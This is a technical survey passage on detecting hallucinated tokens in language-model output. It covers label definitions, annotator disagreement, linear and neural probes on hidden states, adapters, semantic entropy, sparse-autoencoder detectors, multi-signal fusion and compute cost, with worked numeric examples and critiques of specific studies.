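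Here is a calculation with invented numbers. Suppose someone asks for Curie's place and year of birth and the field of her 1903 prize, and an answer counts as correct only if every detail is right. After "born in Warsaw in 18", the model writes "67" with a probability of 60% and "76" with 40%. If it writes "67", it gets the prize right in 70% of the continuations. If it writes "76", it never corrects itself. Then

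V before the choice = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.42.

Writing "76" lowers V from 0.42 to 0, while writing "67" would have raised it to 0.70. V can't fall further at "Chemistry" because it is already 0. If the year had been correct, V would have fallen from 0.70 to 0 at "Chemistry".

| Token | In a false span | Correct completion still possible | Fall in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| "18" | Yes, if the span is "1876" | Yes | About 0 |
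| "76" | Yes | No, for the first time | 0.42 |
| "1903" | Depends on the labeller | No | 0 |
| "Chemistry" | Depends on the labeller | No | 0 |

V(t) is attractive for maths problems because it needs no marked text, only a way to check the final answer. But it fails in several ways because it measures what the model is likely to do next rather than whether a token is true.

The most serious one concerns confident errors. Suppose the model writes "76" with a probability of 99%. V then falls only from 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 before the choice to 0 after it, although the year is just as wrong as before. If a model always makes the same mistake, V is low from the beginning and no single token causes a large drop.

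V can also fall at a true token. If the model could have ended the sentence after the year, the word "and" may lower V because it leads into a subject the model often gets wrong. A false statement may leave V unchanged if the final answer doesn't depend on it, such as a wrong birth year when the question is only about the prize.

Estimating V also takes a lot of compute. With 20 continuations per position and V near 0.4, the standard error is about 0.11, so small drops can't be distinguished from sampling noise. If none of the 20 continuations is correct, V could still be as high as 0.14 (at 95% confidence), so the estimate can't show that a correct answer has become impossible. Even at this sample size, a 300-token answer needs 6,000 continuations. For this reason, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, reject search methods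 that estimate the correctness of intermediate steps by sampling, and use marked spans instead.

### Hedges, corrections and omissions

Hedging weakens a statement, which can make it true. "Curie was born in the 1860s or 1870s" is correct but unhelpful. "Curie was probably born in 1876" is harder to judge, because the date is wrong but "probably" marks it as uncertain. Anyone who marks false spans needs a rule for such cases. A method that extracts claims from the text can also drop the hedge by shortening the sentence to "Curie was born in 1876".

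The three definitions differ more when the model later corrects itself. Suppose it writes "born in 1876, or rather 1867". Under the span definition, "1876" is still wrong. If the corrected text counts as correct, a correct completion was possible throughout, so the sentence has no wrong token under the second definition. V falls at "76" and rises at the correction. The choice of definition matters for a system that acts on token scores, because stopping at "76" would prevent the model from correcting itself.

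With an omission, by contrast, the text contains nothing false to mark. If someone asks which Nobel Prizes Curie won and the model answers only "the 1903 prize in Physics", every token is true but the answer is incomplete. A detector trained on false spans is trained on no examples of this error. Under the other two definitions, the error lies in ending the answer, because until then the model could still have added the 1911 prize.

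### Labels from language models

Marking tokens by hand is slow, so language models label the larger datasets. To build theirs, Obeso and colleagues started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions that call for long factual answers, and wrote about ten times as many new ones. The new set, LongFact++, has questions on 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, and requests for biographies, texts with citations and accounts of famous court cases. The models often refused to answer questions about less famous cases.

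Each model under study then answered the questions, following instructions to include as many names, numbers, dates and places as possible. This produces many errors to learn from, but the answers are also denser in checkable details than ordinary conversation.

In the last step, Claude Sonnet 4 extracted the entities from each answer and checked them with web searches. Obeso and colleagues told it to mark only the entity itself, to judge whether the entity is correct in its context and to ignore small technicalities. It labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information", and the team counted the last two as hallucinated. It also had to copy each span word for word. The team discarded any span that didn't occur in the answer, because Claude sometimes hallucinated too. In one example, it flagged the size of an investment in Facebook by Accel Partners, which the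 answer had never mentioned.

Most spans are short, so the label usually stays close to the false words. In answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, half of the spans have at most 5 tokens and 90% have at most 13. The longer ones often contain relational errors, such as "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". Jackson was a real senator, but if this span is labeled "hallucinated", every token of his name counts as wrong.

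In one of the two main checks on the labels, a person searched the web independently and agreed with the model on 42 of 50 sampled spans (84%). Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 71% and 92%. The check also covered only spans the model had extracted, so it can't reveal errors the model missed.

On the test described earlier, which uses rewritten Wikipedia passages with 904 inserted errors, the labeller had a recall of 80.6% and a false positive rate of 15.8%. It labelled every extracted span that overlapped an inserted error as hallucinated, so the 175 errors it missed were all ones it had failed to extract.

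These figures may be too favourable, because facts from Wikipedia are easy to verify. Inserted errors may also differ from the ones that models make on their own. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection to earlier datasets of altered human text, so they used text that a model had generated.

Min and colleagues reduce the dependence on a single labeller. Their system, TokenHD, detects errors in maths solutions, such as a wrong intermediate result or a faulty inference. Four "critic" models each read a solution several times and copy out the passages they mark as wrong. A language model then adjusts the copies to match the original text exactly, which succeeds in 98.1% of cases. A token's label from each critic is the share of readings in which that critic marked it, so a token marked in three of four readings gets 0.75.

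The system finally combines the four critics in a weighted average:

label of token i = w₁a₁ᵢ + w₂a₂ᵢ + w₃a₃ᵢ + w₄a₄ᵢ, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ = 1

Here a₁ᵢ is the first critic's share for token i, and so on. The team chose the weights that bring the result closest to labels from stronger models, so a critic that often disagrees with those models has less influence. The team then trained the detector, a separate model that reads the finished text, on these fractional labels. The detector doesn't use the internal features of the model that wrote the solution, but a probe could learn from the same labels.

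For the final tests, each token's reference label is the average of the labels from two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3, and the token counts as wrong if the average exceeds 0.5. This kind of averaging can miss an error when the labellers agree that a claim is false but mark different tokens. Suppose two labellers each read the Curie sentence once, and one marks only "1903" while the other marks only "Chemistry". Both tokens average 0.5, so neither counts as wrong.

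Min and colleagues also measured how well each model matches the reference using the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of marked tokens that are wrong. On 500 maths problems, GPT-5 scored 87% and o3 scored 82%. These two scores overstate the match because the reference average includes each model's own marks. The four critics scored between 44% and 71%.

Human raters gave the maths labels 4.63 out of 5, but rating finished labels is easier than finding errors from scratch. The test also leaves out solutions whose final answer is wrong but in which GPT-5 and o3 found no wrong token, so the results don't cover the errors that are hardest to locate.

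### Disagreement between people

Human annotators don't provide a clear standard either. In the 2024 competition mentioned above, five people judged each output as a whole, without marking any words. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* reports that their votes were close to unanimous less often than they would be if hallucination were clear-cut, although it cautions that five people per item may be too few to be sure.

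The follow-up competition in 2025, SemEval-2025 Task 3 or Mu-SHROOM, asked people to mark the hallucinated words in language models' answers in 14 languages. Each token in the dataset has a soft label, which is the share of annotators who marked it, and a hard label, which records whether a majority did. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, examined the Chinese part and found that annotators often disagreed on how much text to mark for the same error, choosing only the noun, the whole phrase or even the entire sentence. In one answer, the majority label covers only the first two of the three characters in the word for "producer". The word was also correct, because the person had produced films.

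Liu and colleagues suspected that the method was at fault and tried another one. Forty participants corrected the 150 answers of the Chinese test set directly in a word processor, with the help of either Google or GPT-4o. Every token that a participant deleted counted as hallucinated. The team then counted how many tokens per answer met different levels of agreement:

| Annotators who had to agree | Marking spans | Rewriting |
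|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 195 | 269 |
| At least 75% | 87 | 226 |
| All | 30 | 157 |

When people marked spans, only 15% of the tokens that at least half of them marked were marked by everyone. When people rewrote the answers instead, the equivalent share was 58%. Part of this difference has causes other than the method. Four people rewrote each answer, while up to six marked spans, and six people are less likely to be unanimous than four. The rewriters also had better search tools than the span annotators, who used only Wikipedia.

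The study also reports an average agreement per token of 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for marking spans. The figure for spans is suspiciously low, because two annotators who flipped a coin for each token would agree half the time. Liu and colleagues calculated it from the published soft labels with a formula that also requires the number of annotators, and using too small a number would lower the result. The figure for rewriting isn't entirely certain either, because the paper elsewhere gives the average as 79.6%. The counts in the table are better evidence because they don't depend on this formula.

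Rewriting also changes what counts as an error. One answer names *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as the first film of the director David Sandberg and adds that the film won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. A participant replaced the title with *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. The deleted sentence was true of *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* and had to be removed only because the answer was now about a different film. Labels from rewriting therefore include the consequences of an error along with the error itself, which may explain some of the additional tokens.

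Participants from outside computer science also deleted more tokens than those from computer science, about 4,070 on average compared with about 3,250. Liu and colleagues suggest that the participants from outside computer science, mostly from the humanities, knew more about the historical and artistic subjects of the questions. Whether participants used Google or GPT-4o made no significant difference.

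People agree much better when they don't have to find the error themselves. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a dataset in four languages, two native speakers per language compared original texts with edited versions and decided whether each edit had introduced a hallucination and, if so, what type. Their agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.74 for Hindi to 0.83 for English. This suggests that much of the disagreement in Mu-SHROOM comes from searching for errors and deciding where they begin and end, rather than from different ideas of what is false.

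### How label noise limits a detector

A probe trained on many examples can average out some of the noise from random labeling mistakes, but systematic mistakes are more harmful. For example, when a web search finds nothing about an obscure but real person, the label in the data of Obeso and colleagues is "Insufficient Information", which counts as hallucinated. A probe trained on many such cases may learn to detect obscurity instead of error.

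Errors that the labeller missed have the opposite effect. Their tokens are labelled correct, so training penalises the probe for rightly flagging them. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues weight tokens inside extracted spans ten times as heavily as the rest.

Even when the rate of false flags seems low, correct entities can make up a large share of those labelled "hallucinated". Suppose a text contains 200 wrong entities, the labeller also extracts 800 correct ones, and its error rates are the same as in the test with inserted errors. It would label about 161 of the wrong entities as hallucinated and never extract the other 39. It would also label about 126 of the correct entities as hallucinated, so 44% of the 287 entities with that label would be correct.

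The same labels limit what a test can measure. A perfect detector, which scores every real error higher than every correct entity, would have an AUROC of only about 0.78 on these labels, because it would give low scores to the 126 correct entities labelled as errors. With 500 wrong and 500 correct entities, its AUROC would be 0.92, since false flags would make up a smaller share of the labels. The best detector of Obeso and colleagues reaches 0.90 on labels of this kind. This may mean that wrong entities are common in the test answers, or that the labeller does better on real model output than on the altered passages. The detector may also have learned to reproduce some of the labeller's mistakes, which would raise its measured score without making it better at finding errors.

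Tests on entities also leave out the words between them. Obeso and colleagues score long answers only on the extracted spans. A false alarm on a harmless "however" therefore doesn't change the false positive rate, but a system that checks every token would stop there.

The choice of labeller can also change the results. When Obeso and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 label 224 of the test answers in addition to Claude Sonnet 4, the AUROC of the same detectors rose from 0.910 to 0.923 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the 70-billion-parameter one. An advantage of 0.01 for one detector over another is therefore about as large as the effect of changing the labeller. The effect might have been larger with a more different labeller, since two models from the same company that follow the same instructions probably share many mistakes.

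## How a detector scores each token

Obeso and colleagues used their labelled entities to train a detector that scores each token. The basic version is a linear probe attached to one layer of the model that writes the text. A stronger version also trains small changes to the layers below the probe. The main tests use two Meta models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (8B) and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion (70B).

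### From hidden state to score

Once the program has chosen a token, the model takes that token as input and computes a hidden state for it at every layer. The probe applies the usual linear formula to the state at about 95% of the model's depth, which is layer 30 of 32 in the 8B model and layer 76 of 80 in the 70B model. The result is a score pᵢ for token i. The hidden state of the 8B model has 4,096 entries, so its detector consists of 4,096 weights w and one offset b. The score for a token is ready before the program picks the next one, so a system could stop right after a wrong token, but not before it.

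The training set contains about 25,000 labelled answers. The two Llama models wrote 19,000 of them, and three other models of 7 to 24 billion parameters wrote 2,000 each. A probe on the 8B model learns from all the answers, because the model produces hidden states for any text it processes, including text from other models.

### Why the loss changes during training

Training adjusts w and b to minimise a loss, a number that grows as the scores move away from the labels. The usual choice for yes-or-no labels is binary cross-entropy:

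BCE(y, p) = −log p if y = 1, and −log(1 − p) if y = 0

For a token labelled wrong, a score of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a score of 0.05 costs 3.00. Obeso and colleagues apply this formula both to single tokens and to the highest score in each labelled span:

loss = (1 − ω) · Σ aᵢ·BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σ BCE(yₛ, highest pᵢ in span s)

The per-token sum covers every token in the answer, weighting each by aᵢ. The span sum covers only the labelled spans. The number ω sets the mix of the two sums and rises from 0 to 1 during training.

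The phrase "born in 2002" shows why both are needed. The label covers all four tokens, but only "02" is wrong. The per-token sum penalises a low score on any of the four. But "born" also occurs in correct phrases, where the label is 0. If 30% of such phrases are false and nothing earlier in the text distinguishes them from the correct ones, the per-token sum is lowest when "born" always scores 0.3, which doesn't help to find the error.

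Here are both terms for two sets of invented scores, leaving out the token weights:

| Scores for "born", "in", "20", "02" | Per-token term | Span term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.90 | 8.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 2.77 | 0.69 |

The scores in the top row locate the error exactly, yet their per-token loss is three times as high as that of the uninformative scores below. Under the span term, the top row has the lower loss, because a false span needs only one high score. In a correct span, the highest score has to be low, so every token has to score low. A constant 0.3 on "born" therefore adds to the loss in every correct phrase and doesn't reduce it in a false phrase where "02" already scores 0.9.

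Training starts with the per-token term because it corrects every token, which makes the first phase more stable. The span term gives feedback on only the highest-scoring token in each span. Early on, the scores are close to arbitrary, so that token may well be a word like "in". Once the scores are roughly right, the span term concentrates them on the most informative token.

Most tokens in an answer lie outside any labelled span and count as correct, so a probe could reach a fairly low loss by giving every token a low score. To counter this, entity tokens get a weight of aᵢ = 10 and the rest get 1. In an answer with 150 entity tokens and 850 others, this raises the entity tokens' share of the total weight from 15% to 64%.

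When ω reaches 1, only the span term remains, so tokens outside the spans no longer affect the loss. The last phase of training therefore does not penalise a high score on an ordinary word such as "however", which matters for a system that checks every token.

### Adapters that change the model

The stronger detector changes the hidden states so that a linear probe can separate errors more easily. It uses low-rank adapters (LoRA) in all layers before the probe. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W of the model fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices to it:

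W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 16, for example, B and A together contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Training adjusts B, A and the probe's weights together.

The model also uses its hidden states to choose the next token, so an adapter that shifts them can change what the model writes. A system could avoid this by generating text with the original model and running the adapted one next to it, but then every token would have to pass through two models. Obeso and colleagues instead add a penalty for changing the model:

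total loss = (1 − λ) · probe loss + λ · penalty

They tried two penalties. The language-modelling penalty is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token of the training answers. The KL penalty measures directly how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities π have moved from the original probabilities π₀:

KL = Σ π(v) · log(π(v) / π₀(v)), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

KL divergence is zero if the original and adapted models give every token the same probability. If the original model gives two tokens 55% and 45% and the adapted model gives them 50% each, it is about 0.005. If the original model gives them 72% and 28% instead, it is about 0.11.

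To see how the adapters change the 8B model, the team measured its KL divergence from the original model on answers to 750 prompts, its score on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice knowledge test), and how often GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to the original's.

| Version of the 8B model | AUROC on LongFact | KL divergence | Preferred to original | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe only | 0.8535 | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
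| Adapters, no penalty | 0.8938 | 0.1048 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| Adapters, language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.8938 | 0.0502 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
| Adapters, language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.8880 | 0.0610 | 47.2% | 72.1% |
| Adapters, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.8898 | 0.0046 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

With a KL penalty of 0.5, the adapters keep nearly all of their advantage over the linear probe, and the model writes about as well as before. The language-modelling penalty is less predictable. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the KL divergence, perhaps because the model overfitted to the training answers.

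Most of the published detection results, however, use the language-modelling penalty with λ = 0.01, under which GPT-4.1 preferred the original 8B model about two-thirds of the time. The original models wrote the test answers, so these results measure how well the adapted model detects errors in the original model's text, whereas in live use it would check its own. For the 8B model, switching to the KL penalty lowers AUROC by only 0.004, and Obeso and colleagues recommend the KL penalty for practical use.

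Some of the changes may be welcome. When the team placed the probe on the last layer and used a weak penalty, the adapted models sometimes expressed more doubt. In one example, the 70B model gave a wrong name for a referee with and without adapters, but the adapted version added that it could not confirm the name. These are individual examples rather than a measured effect.

### Entropy, perplexity and semantic entropy

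Obeso and colleagues compared a trained probe with three uncertainty measures that need no error labels, to see whether the probe was worth training.

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability before it chooses a token:

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

If four tokens each have a probability of 25%, the entropy H is 1.39. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, H is 0.17. Entropy doesn't depend on which token the program then picks.

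Perplexity depends on the chosen token. For a single token with probability p, it is 1/p, so a probability of 40% gives a perplexity of 2.5 and a probability of 1% gives 100. For both measures, as for the probe, an entity's score is the highest value among its tokens.

Entropy and perplexity are also high when the model could express one fact in many ways. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to count meanings instead of wordings. Obeso and colleagues adapted it to long answers in four steps:

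1. Cut the answer off just before the entity.
2. Let the model write ten continuations, each up to twice as long as the entity.
3. Ask GPT-4.1 which continuations entail each other in both directions, and put those into one cluster.
4. Calculate the entropy of the clusters, using each cluster's share of the ten continuations as its probability.

Suppose the text stops after "Marie Curie was born in", and six of ten continuations name Warsaw in various wordings, three name Paris and one names Kraków. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.90. If all ten name Warsaw, the entropy is 0.

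The method has two weaknesses in long text. First, the continuations could also be "Warsaw", "1867" and "a family of teachers", which are all true but have different meanings, so the entropy is high without any error. Second, the score depends only on the text before the entity, so "Warsaw" in one answer and "Paris" in another would get the same score if they followed the same text. Like the other two measures, semantic entropy is also low when the model is confidently wrong.

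### Results on long answers and trivia

This table compares the methods on long answers (LongFact) and short ones (TriviaQA). The recall figures are for a false positive rate of 10%.

| Method | LongFact, 70B: AUROC | LongFact, 70B: recall | LongFact, 8B: AUROC | TriviaQA, 70B: AUROC | TriviaQA, 8B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
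| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

On long answers, the linear probe performs far better than every uncertainty measure. If an answer from the 70B model contained 10 false and 40 correct entities, the probe with adapters would catch about seven of the false ones and wrongly flag four of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this performance too unreliable for production use. A live system would also have to work without the labeller's entity boundaries.

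The advantage over the uncertainty measures holds for models other than Llama and across common entity types. On the three other models, with only 2,000 training answers from each, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.82–0.85 on LongFact, and adapters raised this to 0.87–0.89. For the 8B Llama model, results were similar for dates, people, organisations and other common types.

The exception is TriviaQA, where plain token entropy beat the linear probe on the 8B model, with an AUROC of 0.938 compared with 0.918 and a recall of 86% compared with 76%. This may be partly due to selecting only questions with five correct or five incorrect answers. A model that answers correctly five times in a row usually assigns most of the probability to the correct answer, so its entropy is low. The selection therefore removes many of the correct but uncertain answers that entropy would wrongly flag. However,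 entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.84 on the 70B model under the same selection, perhaps because the larger model is confident in more of its wrong answers.

The team also tried asking the models directly, getting one verdict per sentence by quoting a sentence from a model's own answer and asking whether it contained a hallucination. They used only sentences whose entities were all correct or all false. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on TriviaQA but only between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers, and training the models to answer this question improved the results only slightly. The hidden states evidently contain information about errors that the models' yes-or-no answers don't reflect.

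### A probe with more than one layer

A nonlinear probe should do better than a linear one if the boundary between right and wrong outputs in the space of hidden states isn't flat. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear formula with a small multilayer neural network. The network still takes its input from only one layer of the language model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and makes a prediction for each token.

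Their loss has four terms. A focal loss reduces the weight of tokens that the probe already classifies correctly, so training concentrates on the difficult ones. A span term averages the scores in each span, giving high scores more weight, instead of using only the maximum. A third term penalises giving high scores to many tokens, and a KL term keeps the language model close to its original state.

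On LongFact, the neural network had a higher AUROC than a linear probe (0.953 compared with 0.902), but its recall at a 10% false positive rate was only slightly higher (70.2% compared with 68.9%). On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the linear probe had the higher AUROC (0.965 compared with 0.955), but the neural network had the higher recall (77.0% compared with 73.5%).

These numbers look unreliable. The paper's accuracy and AUROC columns match to the fourth decimal in every row, but they measure different things, so at least one column is probably wrong. Token entropy also has an AUROC of 0.31 on TriviaQA, which means uncertain tokens were more often correct than confident ones. Obeso and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.94 for entropy on TriviaQA answers from the 8B Llama model, which also wrote the answers in this test.

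The description of the method is also inconsistent. Liang and Wang write that the language model stays frozen. In that case its probabilities can't change, the KL term is always zero, and removing the term should have no effect. Yet they report that removing it lowers the AUROC by 0.023. They also mention adapters when discussing this term, so the language model may not have been frozen. This comparison is weak evidence that a nonlinear probe is better than a linear one, although it may well be.

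The usual place to attach a probe, about 95% of the way through a model's layers, may not be the best one. In the study, an automatic search over the layers of the 8B Llama model chose layer 22, about 69% of the way through.

### Sparse features and one verdict per response

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE features instead of the raw hidden state. Its detector, RAGLens, checks answers from language models that are given source passages along with the question. An answer counts as hallucinated if it contradicts the passages or goes beyond them, whether or not it is true. The labels apply to whole answers, so RAGLens makes one prediction per answer.

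RAGLens first computes the SAE features for every token of the answer. It then keeps each feature's highest value in the answer (max-pooling). Next, it ranks the features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's value reduces the uncertainty about the label, and keeps the best ones. In one experiment, the number kept ranged from 1,024 down to 1. The last step is a generalised additive model:

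log-odds of hallucination = β + f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + fₖ(zₖ)

Each z is the pooled value of one feature, and each f is a curve learned from the data. Logistic regression would allow only a straight line for each feature, while a curve can also represent, for example, a feature that matters only above a certain value. In tests on several models and datasets, the additive model did better than logistic regression, a neural network and boosted decision trees.

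Xiong and colleagues support max-pooling with a mathematical argument. Suppose a feature is active on any given token with probability p₁ in hallucinated answers and p₀ in faithful ones, independently of the other tokens. In an answer with T tokens, the probability that the feature is active at least once is

q = 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

With p₁ = 0.05%, p₀ = 0.01% and 200 tokens, q is 9.5% for hallucinated answers and 2.0% for faithful ones. A difference that is tiny on a single token becomes noticeable over the whole answer. If the feature is rare enough for T times p to be far below 1, the information that the pooled value carries about the label is approximately

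I ≈ [π(1 − π) / (2 ln 2)] · T · (p₁ − p₀)² / p̄

where π is the share of hallucinated answers and p̄ the average of p₁ and p₀. For rare features, the information therefore grows in proportion to the length of the answer.

The argument fails for common features. Suppose a feature is active on 5% of tokens in hallucinated answers and 2% of tokens in faithful ones. If answers are 200 tokens long, it will be active at least once in over 99% of hallucinated answers and about 98% of faithful ones, so checking whether it was ever active barely helps to distinguish them. The theorem also doesn't compare max-pooling with other methods, such as averaging, and it assumes that activations are independent, although errors tend to come in runs of several tokens.

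On RAGTruth, a set of answers with human labels, RAGLens reached an AUROC of 0.841 with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 0.896 with the 13-billion-parameter one. The best earlier method that uses internal signals reached 0.746 and 0.850 with the same two models. In a related test on answers from several models, RAGLens reached 0.88 with the 7-billion-parameter model. Asking that model to reason step by step about whether an answer was faithful gave an AUROC of 0.48, no better than chance.

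RAGLens could in principle run during generation, because the highest value so far is easy to update after each token. But it was trained on finished answers, and a threshold that works for a finished answer may not work for its first two sentences. The pooled values can also only rise, so if an early error pushes them up, they stay high for the rest of the answer and make a later error harder to notice.

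### What sparse features add

RAGLens outperforms three earlier probes on internal states, but this comparison does not show that sparse features work better than dense hidden states. On RAGTruth with the smaller model, RAGLens has an AUROC of 0.841, while the probes score between 0.67 and 0.71. The probes differ from RAGLens in more than sparsity. One of them, for example, learns to predict semantic entropy rather than error labels. The advantage of RAGLens could come from pooling over all tokens, from the choice of features or from the curves in its additive model. Isolating the effect of sparsity would require applying the same pooling, selection and additive model to the raw hidden state, which is the kind of matched baseline that Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for.

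One of the team's own experiments suggests that sparsity isn't what helps. Using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Xiong and colleagues compared feature values from before and after the SAE sets the low ones to zero. The earlier values gave better results on all three datasets, with an accuracy of 78.1% compared with 76.1% on RAGTruth and 68.7% compared with 56.4% on TofuEval, a set of dialogue summaries. Each of these earlier values is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries plus a constant, like the output of a linear probe. They are rarely exactly zero, so the theorem about rare activations doesn't apply to them.

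RAGLens is easier to interpret than a linear probe, which has thousands of weights that mean nothing individually. In RAGLens, a person can inspect each feature's curve and the text on which the feature is active. In the 8B Llama model, for example, feature 22790 is active on numbers and times that the source doesn't support, such as "at the age of 34" when no age was given, and the predicted risk rises with the feature's value. Feature 17721 is active on prominent words that do come from the source, and it lowers the predicted risk. GPT-5 wrote these descriptions from 24 examples per feature, so they are hypotheses about what the features represent.

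Because each pooled value comes from a particular token, RAGLens can also show which tokens contributed to a response's score, though it does not give each token a separate probability. Xiong and colleagues tested whether this information is useful by asking the model to revise its answers. Human annotators judged 32 of the 45 original answers to be hallucinated. That number fell to 28 with a simple warning and to 25 with a warning that also pointed to the suspicious tokens. The result is encouraging, but pointing to the tokens reduced the number by only three.

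A dense token probe locates errors more directly because it scores each token as the model writes it, but the score comes with no explanation. A reader who sees "1876" highlighted can't tell whether the probe responded to an unsupported date or just to an obscure person.

### Combining text signals

A detector can also work without internal features from the model that wrote the answer. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) scores each word using 33 other measurements. Twenty describe the text, such as whether a word occurs in the source document and how many new words have appeared in a row. Seven come from an entailment model, which estimates whether the source supports or contradicts each sentence. The remaining six come from TinyLlama, a separate language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and describe how surprising each word is.

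Itkin's detector uses neighbouring words to score each word, because hallucinated words tend to occur together. In RAGTruth, a hallucinated word is followed by another one 90.2% of the time, while a correct word is followed by a hallucinated one only 0.6% of the time. The detector is a recurrent network, which passes information from word to word, and it reads the answer in both directions. A clearly unsupported word can therefore raise the scores of the less obvious words around it in the same span.

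The recurrent network reached an average AUROC of 0.840 on RAGTruth over ten training runs. Logistic regression on the same 33 measurements, applied to one word at a time, reached 0.730. A neural network about the size of the recurrent one, but also limited to one word at a time, reached 0.765. Most of the gain therefore comes from using the sequence rather than from a larger model.

Combining different kinds of signals helped much less. In a single run, the text measurements alone gave an AUROC of 0.832, and all 33 measurements gave 0.845. That difference of 0.013 isn't large, since the detector's AUROC varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.007. The strongest text signals also require a source document, so the result doesn't apply to questions the model answers from memory.

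A probe on hidden states scores each token separately, but the hidden state it uses already depends on all the earlier tokens. Itkin's claim that earlier detectors, including these probes, judge each token in isolation is therefore only partly true of probes. A sequence model may still help with internal signals too. Lookback Lens, a detector from 2024, measures how much of the model's attention goes to the source and how much to the text it has generated. Its original logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.73 on RAGTruth, and Itkin's recurrent network reached 0.838 with the same kind of attention data.

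Detecting individual hallucinated words remains hard. Only 5.6% of the words in RAGTruth are hallucinated, and the recurrent network had an F1 score of just 0.24 at a threshold of 0.5. F1 is low partly because training weights hallucinated words about 17 times as heavily as the others, which raises the network's scores for all words and makes 0.5 a poor threshold.

### Running cost

The detectors differ more in compute and timing than in AUROC, and their AUROCs aren't directly comparable because they were measured on different datasets and units.

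| Detector | Verdict per | Extra work | When the verdict is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, Obeso and colleagues | Token | One weighted sum per token | During generation |
| Neural network probe, Liang and Wang | Token | A small network per token | During generation |
| Semantic entropy, as adapted to long answers | Entity | Ten continuations per entity and comparisons by GPT-4.1 | After the entity's boundaries are known |
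| RAGLens, Xiong and colleagues | Response | The selected SAE features for every token | After the answer |
| Signal fusion, Itkin | Word | Two other language models and a recurrent network | After the answer |

For the 8B model, a linear probe needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the model itself needs roughly 16 billion. Adapters add little computation, and a developer can merge them into the model's weights so that they add none. RAGLens also takes little compute because it needs only the selected features. With 1,000 features and a hidden state of 4,096 entries, it needs about 4 million multiplications per token, less than 0.1% of what a 7-billion-parameter model requires.

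Semantic entropy requires much more computation. For an answer with 50 entities of five tokens each, the model would have to generate up to 5,000 additional tokens, probably several times the length of the answer. GPT-4.1 would then have to compare up to 45 pairs of continuations for each entity.

Signal fusion takes less computation than that, but in its present form it can't interrupt generation. The entailment model needs complete sentences, and the recurrent network uses the words after an error as well as those before it. The advantage of signal fusion is that it works with models whose internal features are not accessible, such as those that companies offer only as an online service.

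Labelling the training answers accounts for most of the cost of the probes. Obeso and colleagues have published their labels, so developers who want a probe for another model may not have to pay for all of the labelling again.

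## When the signal appears and what it tracks

A linear probe is fast enough to run during generation, but its score may still come too late to stop an error. The timing depends on which hidden state the probe uses.

### Before and after the choice of a token

Let t₁ … tₙ be the tokens of an answer, and hᵢ the hidden state that the model computes after taking in token tᵢ. The model chooses each token from the state before it:

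hᵢ₋₁ → probabilities → tᵢ → hᵢ → probabilities → tᵢ₊₁

Obeso and colleagues score token tᵢ from hᵢ, which exists only once tᵢ is part of the input, so the score comes one step after the model chooses the token. A gate, a rule that interrupts generation when a score exceeds a threshold, can then keep a wrong token from the reader but can't prevent the model from choosing it.

| Moment | State available | What the state depends on | What a gate can still do |
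|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer begins | Last token of the prompt | The question | Prevent the whole answer |
| Just before token i is chosen | hᵢ₋₁ | The question and t₁ … tᵢ₋₁ | Prevent the choice of tᵢ |
| After token i is read back in | hᵢ | The question and t₁ … tᵢ | Withhold tᵢ and prevent tᵢ₊₁ |

For the first token of an answer, the top two rows describe the same state.

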